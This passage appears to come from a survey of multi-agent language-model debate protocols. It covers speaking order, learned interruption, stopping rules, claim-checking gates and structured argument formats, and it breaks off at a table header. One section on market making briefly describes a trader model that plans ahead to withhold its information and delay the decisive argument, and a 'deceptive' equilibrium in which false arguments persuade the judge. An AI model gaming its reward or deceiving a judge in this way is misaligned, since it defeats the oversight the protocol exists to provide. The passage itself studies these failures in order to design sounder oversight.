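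Debate may have a larger advantage over voting with newer models. In *When Debate Helps* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B gained little over a vote by debating, while the newer Qwen3-4B kept a lead over the vote from round to round under the same protocol.

A fair comparison would also give both methods the same amount of computing. If the average sentence takes 25 tokens, a 500-token debate has 20 turns, and the two listeners write about 40 plans. With the same number of model calls, a designer could instead collect about 40 more independent answers and put them all to a vote. Kimura and colleagues leave the trade-off between accuracy and the number of calls to future work.

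### How much of the gain comes from speaking order

The interruptible protocol raised accuracy over fixed order by 12.3 points when two agents started wrong and by 10.5 when one did. Dynamic order, which chooses the next speaker by urgency but doesn't allow interruptions to whole messages, raised it by 6.5 and 5.1 points. About half of the improvement therefore came from choosing the next speaker by urgency.

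Fixed order was also an unusually weak baseline, because a wrong agent always spoke first. When two agents started wrong, both spoke before the agent with the right answer. A random order would have let the right agent open a third of those debates. Some of the benefit of dynamic order may come from not always having a wrong agent speak first.

Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, measured the effect of speaking order. In each debate, two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model spoke in turn for four rounds and then voted. The study used ten combinations of models and four sets of multiple-choice questions, and changed only whether the stronger model spoke first or last.

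| | Strong model last | Strong model first |
|---|---|---|
| Its answer prevailed when it and the weak model had initially disagreed | 58.8% | 79.8% |
| Accuracy of the final vote | 66.4% | 68.8% |

Speaking first raised the strong model's influence by 21 points but the group's accuracy by only 2.3 points. One reason is that the influence figure covers only about 45% of the questions, those where the two sides disagreed at first and one of their answers won. Even on those, the strong model was sometimes wrong, so giving it more influence also spread some of its errors.

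Speaking order probably affected accuracy more in Kimura and colleagues' test than in Xu and colleagues' debates. Kimura and colleagues used a fixed order in which the first speaker was always wrong, so its extra influence could only hurt. In Xu and colleagues' debates, the first speaker was sometimes right, so its influence helped on some questions and hurt on others. A control with a random speaking order would have shown how much of the 5 to 6.5 points was due to the order.

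Xu and colleagues also found a way to offset the disadvantage of speaking last. When the strong model spoke last, prompting it to be less agreeable raised its influence by 9.6 points and the group's accuracy by 1.6 points. Prompting it to be more agreeable lowered accuracy by 5.1 points. Also prompting the weak models to be more agreeable gave the less agreeable strong model still more influence, but reduced accuracy from 68.1% to 67.2%. A more influential speaker also suppresses some of the others' good ideas.

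Choosing speakers by urgency could help more reliably if agents with the right answer tend to report higher urgency. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves a related result for Choi and colleagues' mathematical model. If agents give more weight to confident messages, and confidence is correlated with being right, an agent's expected belief in the right answer rises from round to round instead of staying the same. Urgency is similar, but it determines who speaks rather than how much weight a message gets.

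### What interruption adds

The other half of the gain came from revealing one sentence at a time, allowing interruptions and allowing silent turns, but Kimura and colleagues did not test these changes separately. The closest evidence they give is a count of how listeners' answers changed after each interruption and after each completed turn, meaning a statement the speaker finished without interruption. They counted a turn as helpful if the speaker was right and at least one wrong listener switched to the right answer, and as harmful if the speaker was wrong and at least one right listener switched to a wrong answer. They left out moments when all three agents were right or all three were wrong.

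| Improved / worsened | Two agents wrong at the start | One agent wrong at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Interruptions | 15.2% / 7.1% | 12.2% / 5.2% |
| Completed turns, interruptible | 14.3% / 6.5% | 10.5% / 3.7% |
| Completed turns, dynamic order | 18.1% / 11.3% | 17.6% / 9.2% |
| Completed turns, fixed order | 13.6% / 18.5% | 13.6% / 13.0% |

The interruption percentages come from 533 events in which two agents started out wrong and 1,308 in which one did. Most interruptions did not change any agent's answer in a way these categories count, but those that did helped about twice as often as they hurt.

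That ratio is better than chance. If three agents spoke equally often and were equally persuasive whether right or wrong, the rates of improvement and worsening would be about equal. A lone right agent would speak a third of the time and have two wrong listeners to convert, while the two wrong agents would speak two thirds of the time and have one right listener to mislead. The same balance holds with two right agents and one wrong one. The ratio was near or below this balance with fixed order, and well above it with the two protocols that choose speakers by urgency. This suggests that urgency gave right agents more turns or better-timed ones.

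The table gives less support to interruption itself, because interruptions were about as useful as completed turns. In the interruptible protocol, improvements exceeded harms by 8.1 and 7.0 points after interruptions, and by 7.8 and 6.8 points after completed turns.

However, these counts may miss the main benefit of interrupting, because they measure only what happened after the interrupter spoke and not what the deleted sentences would have done. Completed turns did harm less often in the interruptible protocol than under dynamic order, which is indirect evidence that deletion helped, since listeners may have cut off the most misleading statements. But completed turns also did good less often, so they may just have been shorter and less likely to change anyone's mind.

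Extra thinking is another possible explanation. Listeners write a new plan after every sentence in the interruptible protocol, but only after every message under dynamic order, so they reconsider their answers more often for the same amount of public text. To separate these explanations, researchers could reveal sentences one at a time and collect all the plans, but ignore every request to interrupt. If accuracy stayed near 49.5% and 79.2%, the deletions would not explain the result.

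### Revealing sentences without interruptions

Some evidence on gradual disclosure by itself comes from pipelines rather than debates. In a pipeline, each agent passes its reasoning to the next, which continues the work. *Streaming Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared passing on a complete response with streaming, in which the next agent receives each reasoning step as soon as it is finished and starts working from it. The receiving agent cannot interrupt or reply.

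Streaming improved average accuracy on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming by 7.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6, 7.2 for GLM-5.2 and 1.5 for GPT-5.4. Yang and colleagues' explanation is that early steps are usually more reliable than late ones on hard problems, and that an agent that has already started reasoning from good early steps is less affected by a bad late one.

They tested the explanation by inserting errors. Streaming scored 24 points higher than complete responses when the errors were in the last steps, but 36 points lower when the errors were in the first steps.

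The position of an error matters because streaming gives the early steps more weight. In their mathematical model, a correct step raises the next agent's chance of reasoning correctly by *δ* and a wrong step lowers it by *ε*. A step that is right with probability *p* then has an expected effect of *pδ* − (1 − *p*)*ε*, which is positive only if *p* is above *ε* / (*δ* + *ε*). If a wrong step lowers the chance by three times as much as a correct step raises it, a step must be right more than 75% of the time to be worth reading. Streaming therefore helps when the early steps are above this threshold and hurts when they are below it.

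The fence estimate is the unfavourable case for this method because its error is in the opening sentence. A listener that receives "each 10-metre interval has one post" on its own and starts calculating may be worse off than one that reads the whole message, especially if the author adds the missing post further down. Revealing sentences one at a time gives a false opening sentence extra weight, so it is risky in a debate protocol unless a listener can object and does.

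### Early and late corrections

Kimura and colleagues base the case for early correction partly on an experiment in *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Feng and colleagues gave single models false equations along with mathematics problems the models could normally solve. They then inserted a true correction at different points in the reasoning. Corrections worked best in the first 10% of the steps and became less effective later. For the smallest model (1 billion parameters), a correction after that point could leave accuracy lower than no correction.

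Even when the correction came at the first step, the three models tested still scored 13% to 35% below their accuracy without the false equations. These corrections were always true, whereas an agent that interrupts a debate may be wrong. When Feng and colleagues inserted a false correction at the first step, it helped far less than a true one and could make the smallest model perform worse.

The same experiment raises doubts about whether listeners will notice the error. The models had solved all of these problems before, but without special instructions they properly corrected the false equations in about 10% of cases. When the prompt told them to look for errors and correct them, they did so in 48%. An agent that can count fence posts correctly by itself might therefore still accept a false premise when someone else states it.

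In debates, too, agents that agree early are less likely to accept a later correction. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, used language models to label the errors in 3,211 debates that ended with a wrong answer and 500 that ended with a right one. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35%. But agents kept a wrong view of the problem despite correction in 60% of the failed debates and only 8% of the successful ones. Agents that had agreed too early were 1.6 times as likely as usual to ignore a later correction. Harder questions could cause both problems, so this doesn't prove that early agreement makes agents ignore corrections.

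Kimura and colleagues examined the timing of interruptions in debates where two agents started wrong. They grouped interruptions by the number of tokens already revealed, in steps of 50, and compared how often right interrupters corrected a listener with how often wrong interrupters misled one. Between 50 and 199 tokens, right interrupters succeeded relatively often, and in many groups they succeeded more often than wrong ones. Between 300 and 349 tokens, wrong interrupters succeeded more often.

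A late interruption by a wrong agent may do more harm because less of the budget remains for a reply. The prompt's instruction to raise urgency when few tokens are left may add to the problem. But the evidence for this reversal is weak. The 533 interruptions are split into ten groups of about 53, and the comparison splits each group again into right and wrong interrupters. A success rate of 20% based on 25 interruptions has a standard error of 8 percentage points, so one reversed group could easily be due to chance.

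### Repair in human conversation

Kimura and colleagues also took the idea of early correction from conversation analysis, the study of how people organise talk. In this field, "repair" means the ways people deal with problems in speaking, hearing or understanding. *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* counted 2,053 repairs started by a listener in 48.5 hours of talk in several languages, about one every 1.4 minutes.

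But people rarely interrupt to make these repairs. Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks found in *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (1977) that listeners nearly always wait until the speaker has finished, and often a moment longer, which gives speakers a chance to correct themselves. When listeners do step in, they usually point to the problem, and the speaker then fixes it.

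In one example, a boy playing tag counts "six, eleven, eight, nine, ten". A girl who has noticed the error waits until he reaches ten to question it. He repeats the mistake, another girl asks "Eleven?", and he corrects himself to seven.

Kendrick (2015), in *The intersection of turn-taking and repair*, timed 169 repairs started by listeners in English conversations. The most common delay after the speaker finished was about 700 milliseconds, compared with about 300 for answers to yes-or-no questions. Outright corrections came faster, typically after 200 to 300 milliseconds, but there were only 12.

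These findings support quick repair but not interruption. A turn in conversation is often only a sentence long, so a listener who waits for the end still responds close to the error. A language model's message can run to a page, and by the end the other agents have read all the costings, so the findings don't show that interrupting would be a mistake for models.

The human pattern suggests a milder rule that Kimura and colleagues did not test. Their listeners can only stay silent or take the floor, and taking the floor deletes the rest of the speaker's statement. A protocol could instead let C ask "One post per interval, or one more at the end?" while A keeps the rest of its statement. If A has the answer ready, it continues and none of the statement is lost. If A repeats the mistake, C can still interrupt.

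## Deciding when to interrupt a speaker or end the debate

In Kimura and colleagues' protocol, the listeners rate the urgency of their own interruptions without being trained to do so. *Learning to Interrupt in Language-based Multi-agent Communication* describes HandRaiser, a listener that learned from examples when to interrupt.

The speaker sends its message in chunks of a fixed size, by default 16 tokens (about a dozen words). After each chunk, the listener reads the conversation so far and answers yes or no to whether it should interrupt. If it answers yes, the speaker stops and the listener replies to the part it has received. Interrupting is meant to save time. Models write much more slowly than they read, so the researchers measure efficiency by the total number of tokens the agents write.

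### How the listener learned

Two quantities determine whether an interruption is a good one. Both compare interrupting now with letting the speaker finish.

- Δcost is the change in the expected number of tokens written from that point on. The unspoken chunks count as savings, but the agents may write more later because the listener missed something.
- Δperf is the change in expected task performance, such as the chance that a judge picks the right answer.

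An interruption has a positive payoff if Δcost is below zero and Δperf is zero or higher. The researchers estimated both by sampling:

1. They split a message into chunks and treated the end of each chunk as a possible interruption.
2. At each of these points, the listener replied to the partial message and the agents continued to the end of the task, with any later interruptions placed at random.
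3. They repeated this ten times and averaged the cost and the performance.
4. They compared the averages with those for the uninterrupted message. If interrupting was cheaper and did no harm to performance, they labelled the point "yes", and otherwise "no".
5. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters to predict the label from the conversation and the partial message.

Chunk size matters because each yes-or-no decision uses one token. A message of *L* tokens in chunks of *c* tokens requires up to *L*/*c* decisions, and an interruption saves at least one chunk, or *c* tokens. An interruption therefore always saves more tokens than the decisions use if *c* > *L*/*c*, or equivalently *c* > √*L*. For a message of 400 tokens, the chunks should be longer than 20 tokens.

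This guarantee applies only to a single message that the listener interrupts. If the listener never interrupts, deciding whether to do so adds work with no benefit, and a badly timed interruption can still lengthen the rest of the conversation. In practice, very small chunks had no advantage, because four more words rarely changed the listener's decision.

### Interrupting too early

Models that were only prompted to interrupt did so too soon. In Text Pictionary, one agent describes a secret word and another guesses it. Prompting a Llama-8B guesser to interrupt reduced its success rate from 74.3% to 50.0% and increased token use from 346 to 461. In a meeting-scheduling task, prompted listeners interrupted after the first chunk 87.6% of the time, although a typical message had 3.8 chunks. They then had to ask for what they had missed, and the average conversation grew from 11.5 messages to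 15.

Overconfidence seems to be the cause. When asked how well it understood a partial description, GPT-4o usually answered "good" or "fully" even when its guess was wrong.

HandRaiser matched the original 74.3% in Text Pictionary while using 262 tokens. Across all three tasks, it used 32.2% fewer tokens than full messages. It still made some of the same mistakes, such as sometimes interrupting right after being told that its last guess was wrong and missing the clue that followed.

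The third task was a judged debate on 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. A moderator could interrupt either debater and then chose between the two answers.

| | Llama-8B moderator: success | Cost in tokens | Llama-70B moderator: success | Cost in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full messages | 52.0% | 1,531 | 64.7% | 1,617 |
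| Debaters told to be concise | 52.3% | 829 | 65.7% | 847 |
| HandRaiser | 58.3% | 782 | 65.7% | 806 |

HandRaiser halved the cost, but asking the debaters to be concise saved nearly as much. For the larger moderator, the two methods had the same success rate. The smaller moderator's success rate was six points higher with HandRaiser, but it had a standard deviation of eight points between runs, so the gain may be due to chance. With full messages, that moderator did little better than choosing between the two answers at random.

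### Hearing enough is different from hearing a mistake

HandRaiser learned to interrupt a speaker once it had enough information to continue the task, but a protocol that limits false claims needs a listener that interrupts when the speaker is wrong. Although the prompt mentioned mistakes as a reason to interrupt, the training labels don't record whether the speaker's claim was true.

Suppose agent A is explaining that a 100-metre fence needs 10 posts. If the listener waits, the agents write another 600 tokens on average and reach the right count half the time. HandRaiser's rule would label three possible interruptions as follows:

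| Average result of interrupting | Label |
|---|---|
| 500 tokens, right 50% of the time | Yes |
| 500 tokens, right 45% of the time | No |
| 700 tokens, right 80% of the time | No |

The last interruption is the most valuable, but the rule disallows it because the correction takes extra words. The rule also rewards interrupting a correct speaker if the listener can finish the task without the rest of the explanation.

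To train a listener to correct errors, researchers would have to change several things:

- The label should accept some extra cost for a gain in accuracy. One option is to score each interruption as Δperf − λΔcost. If λ charges one percentage point of accuracy for every 100 tokens, the last interruption in the table scores 29 and the first scores 1.
- The training messages should contain false claims at known positions. They should also include true claims that sound wrong, and errors that the speaker corrects a sentence later, so that the listener learns when to wait.
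- In a consensus debate, Δperf should count how many agents end up with the right answer, since a false claim can mislead any of them.
- Each estimate needs more samples. If the agents succeed about half the time, the difference between two averages of ten continuations has a standard error of about 22 percentage points, which would hide most real effects on accuracy.

### When to end the debate

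After each round, a moderator must decide whether to continue the debate. *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026) warns that stopping too early can leave opposing arguments unresolved. But extra rounds can lead agents to abandon correct answers, as happened in studies by Choi and colleagues and by Wynn and colleagues.

The simplest adaptive rule is to stop when the agents agree. In *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026), a model scores how closely the agents' positions align after each round, and a statistical test determines whether to stop. The paper presents this as a way to save computing that "does not improve an answer by itself". The score measures agreement rather than correctness, so three agents that all count 10 posts align as closely as three that all count 11.

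### A judge who can ask for another round

*Exploring Health Misinformation Detection with Multi-Agent Debate* (Chen, Tsai and Peng, 2025) lets the judge decide when to end the debate. The system searches for articles about a health claim and checks whether they agree. If they mostly do, it accepts their verdict without a debate. Otherwise, one agent argues for the claim and another against it, and after each round the judge answers "support", "refute" or "continue". After five rounds, the judge must choose "support" or "refute".

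Compared with using the articles alone, adding the debate raised the F1 score, which balances false alarms against misses, from 74.3 to 82.4 on one set of claims and from 78.3 to 81.4 on another. On a third set it fell from 85.5 to 83.1, but only about 66 claims in that set went to debate, so the drop could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues did not compare their judge with a fixed number of rounds, so it's unclear whether the "continue" option helped.

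This rule is weak because the judge relies on the same judgment to decide who is right and whether to continue the debate. If a misleading argument convinces the judge in the first round, it has no reason to ask for a second. If the judge is still undecided after the fifth round, it has to guess because it has reached the round limit.

Hu, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Moderator*, trained a moderator to decide whether to stop or continue the debate. During training, it earned a point for stopping when at least one debater had the right answer, or for continuing when none did. If it stopped, it earned another point for giving the right answer itself. Unlike HandRaiser's labels, this reward does not penalize token use.

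Training raised the moderator's average accuracy in tests on five benchmarks from 52.7% to 57.3% with Llama-3.1-8B and from 56.5% to 60.8% with Qwen-2.5-7B. Each debate had two debaters and at most five rounds. The improvement includes better choices between answers as well as better timing.

The reward can still favour stopping on a wrong answer. Let *r* be the chance that a debater has the right answer and *c* the chance that the moderator would give it. Stopping earns *r* + *c* points on average, and continuing earns 1 − *r*, whether or not another round would help. Stopping therefore scores higher whenever 2*r* + *c* is above 1. If *r* is 40% and *c* is 30%, the moderator scores higher on average by stopping, even though its answer would be wrong 70% of the time.

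### Stopping when beliefs level off

A program can also track changes in the agents' beliefs. *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) measures how much the group's uncertainty falls from round to round. If the group's average belief in an answer rises from 50% to 90% and then to 92%, the last round added little. The debate ends when progress has levelled off for long enough and the evidence is good enough.

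*RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026) combines a measure of agreement with a score for reasoning. A separate model, the auditor, scores each agent's reasoning from 0 to 1 for its logic, evidence, treatment of alternatives and causal claims. The auditor has no access to the correct answer.

Disagreement is the uncertainty in the agents' average belief minus the average of their individual uncertainties. If one agent is certain the answer is 10 posts and another is certain it is 11, the average belief is evenly split and disagreement is one bit, the maximum for two agents. If both are certain it is 10, disagreement is zero. The debate ends successfully when disagreement has stayed near zero for a set number of rounds and the average reasoning score has reached its target. If the reasoning is good but the agents still disagree, the system declines to answer and states what evidence would settle the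 question.

RAudit also checks for agents that agree merely to conform. It raises a warning when disagreement falls while the evidence the agents cite overlaps less. This could catch an agent that gives in without a reason, but if both agents rely on the same false passage, their evidence overlaps more and the check raises no warning.

The reasoning score doesn't remove this problem, because a wrong answer can follow logically from a false premise, as in "Each interval has one post, and there are ten intervals, so there are ten posts." Chang and Geng found a related limit when the auditor checked one model at a time. All five models stayed wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions about cause and effect despite the auditor's criticism, often with reasoning that looked rigorous.

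*Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) replaces the auditor with a record of past debates whose right answers are known. After each round, the system finds the past debates that looked most similar at that stage and calculates how often their leading answer was right. It then subtracts a margin for differences between the debates and another for the limited sample. If the result is above a chosen threshold, the system gives its answer. If the result doesn't pass the threshold within four rounds, a person decides.

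For example, suppose the leading answer was right in 97% of the 512 past debates most similar to the current one. After subtracting 1 percentage point for differences between those debates and the current one, and 7.6 points for the sample size, the program can count on a reliability of about 88%. With only 128 similar debates, the sampling margin is about 15 points, so even a perfect record would not meet a 90% threshold.

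On the benchmarks where confidence was high enough for the rule to act, it answered up to 84% of questions without a person, with up to 96% accuracy. It can still stop on a wrong answer when a question is harder than it looks. By default, the program summarizes each debate with two numbers: the average probability the agents give the leading answer, and that answer's lead over the next one. Agents that are confident because they share a misconception produce the same numbers as agents that are confident and right.

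### Market making: stopping when no argument changes the prediction

Evan Hubinger proposed a different rule in *AI safety via market making* (2020). One model, the predictor, estimates what a human judge will believe after hearing all the arguments. Another model, the trader, looks for the argument that will change this estimate the most.

1. The predictor estimates the probability that the judge will end up accepting a claim.
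2. The trader presents an argument.
3. The predictor updates its estimate.
4. The trader and the predictor repeat these steps until the estimate stops moving.
5. The judge reads all the arguments and gives a final answer, which serves to train the predictor.

The name comes from prediction markets, where people bet on whether something will happen and the price reflects its probability. Someone with information that would move the price can profit from it, so a stable price suggests that nobody has more such information. After training, people use only the predictor and ask it questions directly.

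In the fence example, the predictor might start with a 90% chance that the judge will accept 10 posts. The trader then points out that a 10-metre fence has one interval and two posts, and the predictor lowers its estimate to 10%. If the trader finds no argument that moves the estimate much further, the process ends, and the predictor expects the judge to reject the claim.

Hubinger's proposal requires a trader that considers only its reward for the current step. A trader that planned ahead could earn more by releasing its information in tiny pieces, which would let it delay the decisive argument. In an interruptible debate, by contrast, small pieces give listeners more chances to object.

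A stable prediction shows only that the trader's arguments no longer change the judge's expected belief, which may still be false. Hubinger acknowledges that the process could settle on a "deceptive" equilibrium, in which false arguments convince the judge more than true ones. It could also settle too soon if the trader can't find the flaw. He suggests letting each new trader question earlier ones to expose their lies, but this works only if the trader detects the lie and the judge understands the explanation.

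According to a comment on the post, another problem with market making is that the judge has to reach the conclusion from the arguments instead of just deciding which of two debaters is right. Suppose the judge can add only two numbers at a time and has to find the sum of 1,000 numbers. In a debate, one side can state the sums of the two halves, and the other can challenge the half that is wrong. After about ten steps, they reach a sum the judge can check. In market making, the judge would need about 1,000 steps. If the process has to stop before then, the judge's belief may still be a guess.

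*From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) tested a simplified version with language models. The predictor estimated whether a claim was true, instead of what a human judge would believe, and the researchers did not train either model. The process stopped when the last three estimates were within 0.2 of each other, or after ten estimates.

For Qwen3-8B, the final estimate was more accurate than the predictor's first one on all five sets of questions, by 11 to 18 percentage points, but for GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, accuracy fell on four of the five sets each. Because the comparison was with a single attempt, some of the gains may come from extra thinking rather than the trader's arguments.

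The threshold of 0.2 can end the process while the predictor's estimate is still changing. Estimates of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.54 meet the condition, so the claim would be judged true, although one more step of the same size would reverse the verdict. A tighter threshold would fix this, but it would not correct errors that the predictor and trader share. Gho and colleagues used the same model for both roles in every test, so if that model wrongly assumes one post per interval, the estimate can be stable and wrong from the start.

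## Checking and filtering claims before other agents rely on them

A protocol can also check an agent's finished message before other agents build on it. The check helps only if the protocol acts on the result.

### A gate on single claims

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that intercepts every message between agents and treats every new claim as untrusted. The program keeps a record of earlier claims, with their sources and the claims that support or contradict them, and marks each one as confirmed or unverified.

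1. Splitting. A language model splits the message into atomic claims, the smallest statements that someone could check separately.
2. Comparing. A small classifier compares each claim with the confirmed ones. A claim that follows from them is green, a claim that contradicts them is red, and any other claim is yellow.
3. Checking. Depending on the policy, the program looks up yellow claims in a knowledge base, and a language model judges them. Claims it finds true turn green and claims it finds false turn red. The rest stay yellow.
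4. Delivering or returning. If the message has no red claims, the program delivers it, with a warning label on anything still yellow. Green claims enter the record as confirmed. If the message has a red claim, the program returns it to its author with the evidence against the claim and an instruction to rewrite it. After a set number of failed attempts, the program drops the red claims and delivers the rest.

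The three policies differ only in how they treat yellow claims:

- Speed delivers them with a warning label and checks none.
- Balanced checks those from influential agents, such as the ones that summarize or decide for the group.
- Strict checks all of them.

Suppose the record for the fence debate starts with two confirmed claims from the task, that the fence is 100 metres long and that it has a post every 10 metres, including both ends. In its message, A claims that "each 10-metre interval has one post" and "the fence needs 10 posts". Both claims conflict with the task, but only a calculation shows this, so a classifier that compares sentences would probably mark them yellow.

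Under Speed, B and C receive the claims with a warning. Under Balanced, the same happens unless A has an influential role. Under Strict, the program checks both claims. If the checker notices the missing post, the claims turn red and A has to rewrite its estimate with 11 posts, 11 holes and 22 bags of concrete.

If the checker makes the same mistake as A, the gate is worse than having no gate, because it blocks the correction. The claim "the fence needs 10 posts" enters the record as confirmed. When C later writes, correctly, that the fence needs 11, its claim contradicts the record, so the program returns C's message and eventually drops the claim.

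### How well the gate contained errors

Xie and colleagues planted one false claim in each run of a team of agents and recorded whether the final output relied on it. They stated the claim plainly in some runs and made it look credible in others. The tasks were data analysis, mathematics and general-knowledge questions, and the teams ran on the software frameworks MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph. The teams mostly divided up a job instead of debating one question, so the results may apply only partly to consensus debate.

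| | Outputs free of the planted error | Usable outputs free of it | Tokens per usable output | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

These percentages are not accuracy, because an output can avoid the planted error and still be wrong for another reason.

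The policy that used the fewest tokens provided most of the benefit. Strict used nearly twice as many tokens as Balanced and gained one point, which is about the standard error with roughly 1,080 runs per policy. The value of the extra checks depended on the task. In data analysis, Strict kept 98.9% of outputs free of the error, compared with 83.1% for Speed. On general-knowledge questions, Speed did slightly better, with 92.8% compared with 89.4% for Strict.

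The averages also hide weak results in LangGraph, where a supervisor agent directs the others. The Speed policy kept only 58% of outputs clean in one of the two harder versions of the test, and all three policies kept 77% clean in the other. In a separate test without the gate, an error that started with the supervisor reached every agent, while one that started with an ordinary member reached about 10%. This difference is why influential agents should be checked first.

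Detecting false claims had little effect unless the gate also blocked them. When Xie and colleagues let the gate detect false claims but not return or drop them, only 3.1% of outputs were free of the error, compared with 2.2% with no gate. Becker and colleagues' verifier listed doubtful claims but left them in the transcript, which may explain why it never raised accuracy.

Xie and colleagues model the spread of an error much like an epidemic. In each round, an agent that has adopted the false claim passes it to each of its readers with probability *β* and gives it up with probability *δ*. A new error grows if *βρ* > *δ*, where *ρ* measures how densely the agents are connected. If *n* agents all read each other, *ρ* is *n* − 1.

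For four AutoGen agents, *ρ* is 3. Without a gate, the best-fitting values were *β* = 0.26 and *δ* = 0.10, so *βρ* was 0.78, far above *δ*. The Speed policy cut *β* to 0.05, and the share of agents that had adopted the claim by the end fell from 76% to 17%. But the fitted *δ* also fell to zero, so *βρ*, at 0.15, still exceeded *δ*. According to the model, the error was still spreading, only more slowly, and would reach more agents in a longer exchange.

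The classifier is another weak point, because any claim it wrongly marks green enters the record as confirmed. Xie and colleagues tested several classifiers on human-labelled claims. GPT-4o-mini was more accurate overall than their small default classifier (78.8% against 71.2%), but it marked 20.5% of the claims that did not follow from the evidence green, compared with 2.3% for the small classifier. For a gate, the rate of wrongly approved claims matters more than overall accuracy. The percentages are consistent with a test of only about 52 claims, so the true rates could be quite different.

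### Agreement without shared reasoning

The gate takes messages in whatever form the agents write them. A protocol can instead require a form that makes the reasons easier to check. Wang and Yang (2026), in *The Consistency Illusion*, found that agents often agree on an answer for different reasons, and then designed such a form.

In one of their examples, three agents recommend the drug atropine for a dangerously slow heartbeat. One explains that it stimulates the heart's beta receptors, another that it blocks muscarinic receptors, and a third that it blocks an enzyme. Only the second explanation is correct. All three agents have the right answer, but two of them would reason wrongly about the next question that depends on how the drug works.

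Wang and Yang measure how far agents that chose the majority answer also share their reasoning:

1. A program splits each agent's explanation into steps.
2. It compares every step of one agent with every step of another. If a classifier finds a contradiction, the pair scores −1. Otherwise, the score is the similarity of the two steps in meaning, which is at most 1.
3. Each step keeps its best score. The program averages these scores over both agents' steps and over all pairs of agents, and rescales the result to run from 0 to 1.

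Each step keeps only its best score, so a contradiction can go unnoticed if the other agent also wrote something compatible with that step. The measure also doesn't check whether claims are true, so three agents that all wrongly believe each interval has one post would score close to 1.

Wang and Yang applied it to two sets of about 500 medical questions each, using three copies of Qwen 2.5 72B that read each other's answers once and then revised their own. Among agents that agreed on an answer, the debate reduced contradictions from 10.4% of the compared steps to 3.5% on the first set, and from 14.4% to 5.4% on the second. But the similarity of their reasoning fell from 0.801 to 0.787 on the first set and from 0.801 to 0.769 on the second. Wang and Yang conclude that the agents had removed visible conflicts without coming to share reasons.

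The evidence for this is mixed. The measure leaves out the questions on which no two agents gave the same answer after the debate, about 15% of the total. If they all counted as full contradictions, the debate would have increased contradictions. The drop in the combined score was too small to distinguish from chance on the first set. It was clearer on the second set, and larger still with Llama 3.3 70B.

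*Preventing Error Propagation in Multi-Agent AI through Runtime Monitoring* (Sakib and Das, 2026) proposes using the difference between two agents' reasoning as a warning during the exchange. The paper reports what happened when two models read each other's reasoning, but it doesn't report a test of whether the warning detects errors. On cybersecurity questions, the weaker model corrected 20 wrong answers and changed one right answer to a wrong one. On networking questions, the stronger model changed slightly more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

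### Stating a claim, a ground and a stance

Wang and Yang's Grounded Debate Protocol changes only the prompt. Each agent writes its argument in labelled fields:

- Claim: a single statement that could turn out to be false.
- Ground: a named fact, mechanism or guideline that supports the claim.
- Stance: from the second round on, whether the agent agrees with, disagrees with or extends a specific claim by another agent, with a one-sentence reason. To disagree, an agent must give a ground of its own.

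An agent may change its answer only if it sees a more convincing ground or finds a factual error in its own reasoning.

In the fence debate, A would have to write "each interval has one post" as a separate claim and give a ground for it, perhaps "the posts stand 10 metres apart". C would have to dispute a particular claim and give a ground, rather than simply reply with a different total. The dispute would then be about the false claim instead of the costings.

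With this format, the similarity of the agents' reasoning rose during the debate from about 0.84 to 0.91 on both sets of questions, but contradictions still appeared in 9.8% and 12.7% of the compared steps. Wang and Yang also examined the 50 correct answers with the least shared reasoning under each protocol. After ordinary debate, agents had cited conflicting facts in 2 of these cases on the first set and 1 on the second. With the new format, they had done so in 12 and 15. Recording conflicts is useful for limiting errors because a checker can examine only the conflicts that agents write down.

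The format made the agents' messages about 9% longer and required no extra model calls. Some of the added similarity probably reflects shared wording, since agents that must respond to each other's claims will repeat parts of them. Removing the field labels weakened the effect by only 6% to 10%, but this test leaves the repeated phrases in place.

The protocol did not make the answers more accurate. Compared with ordinary debate, accuracy was 2.4 points lower with Qwen on both sets and 6 points lower with Llama on 100 questions, though these differences could all be due to chance. The protocol doesn't check whether a ground is true or supports its claim. For example, A's ground about posts standing 10 metres apart is true, but the claim doesn't follow from it.

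### Quotations and outside evidence

When an agent supports a claim by quoting a source, a program can check the quotation without a language model. The program searches the source for the exact words and marks the quotation as verified if it finds them. Michael and colleagues let debaters show judges quotations verified this way. The agents' misconceptions don't affect the search, and it catches every invented quotation.

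The program doesn't check whether a quotation is misleading. Suppose a fencing guide contains the sentence "Allow one post per panel, plus one for the far end." If Agent A quoted only "Allow one post per panel", the program would mark the quotation as verified. C can expose the omission by quoting the rest of the sentence, but only if C has access to the guide and checks it. If no agent does, the verified label makes the false count more convincing.

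Agents can also search for new evidence during the debate. In *Tool-MAD* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026), two agents decide whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. One searches a collection of Wikipedia articles and the other searches the web. In every round after the first, each agent reads its opponent's last answer, may rewrite its search query, retrieves three documents and answers again.

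The system scores each response for faithfulness and relevance. Faithfulness is the share of its statements that a language model finds to be supported by the retrieved documents. Relevance is how closely the response fits the original question. The debate ends if both agents give the same answer and their scores pass 0.7 for faithfulness and 0.8 for relevance. If this hasn't happened after three rounds, a judge decides, with access to the whole debate and the average scores.

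Jeong and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on 200 claims from each of four fact-checking collections, and varied the agents' access to evidence.

| Evidence available to the two agents | Average accuracy |
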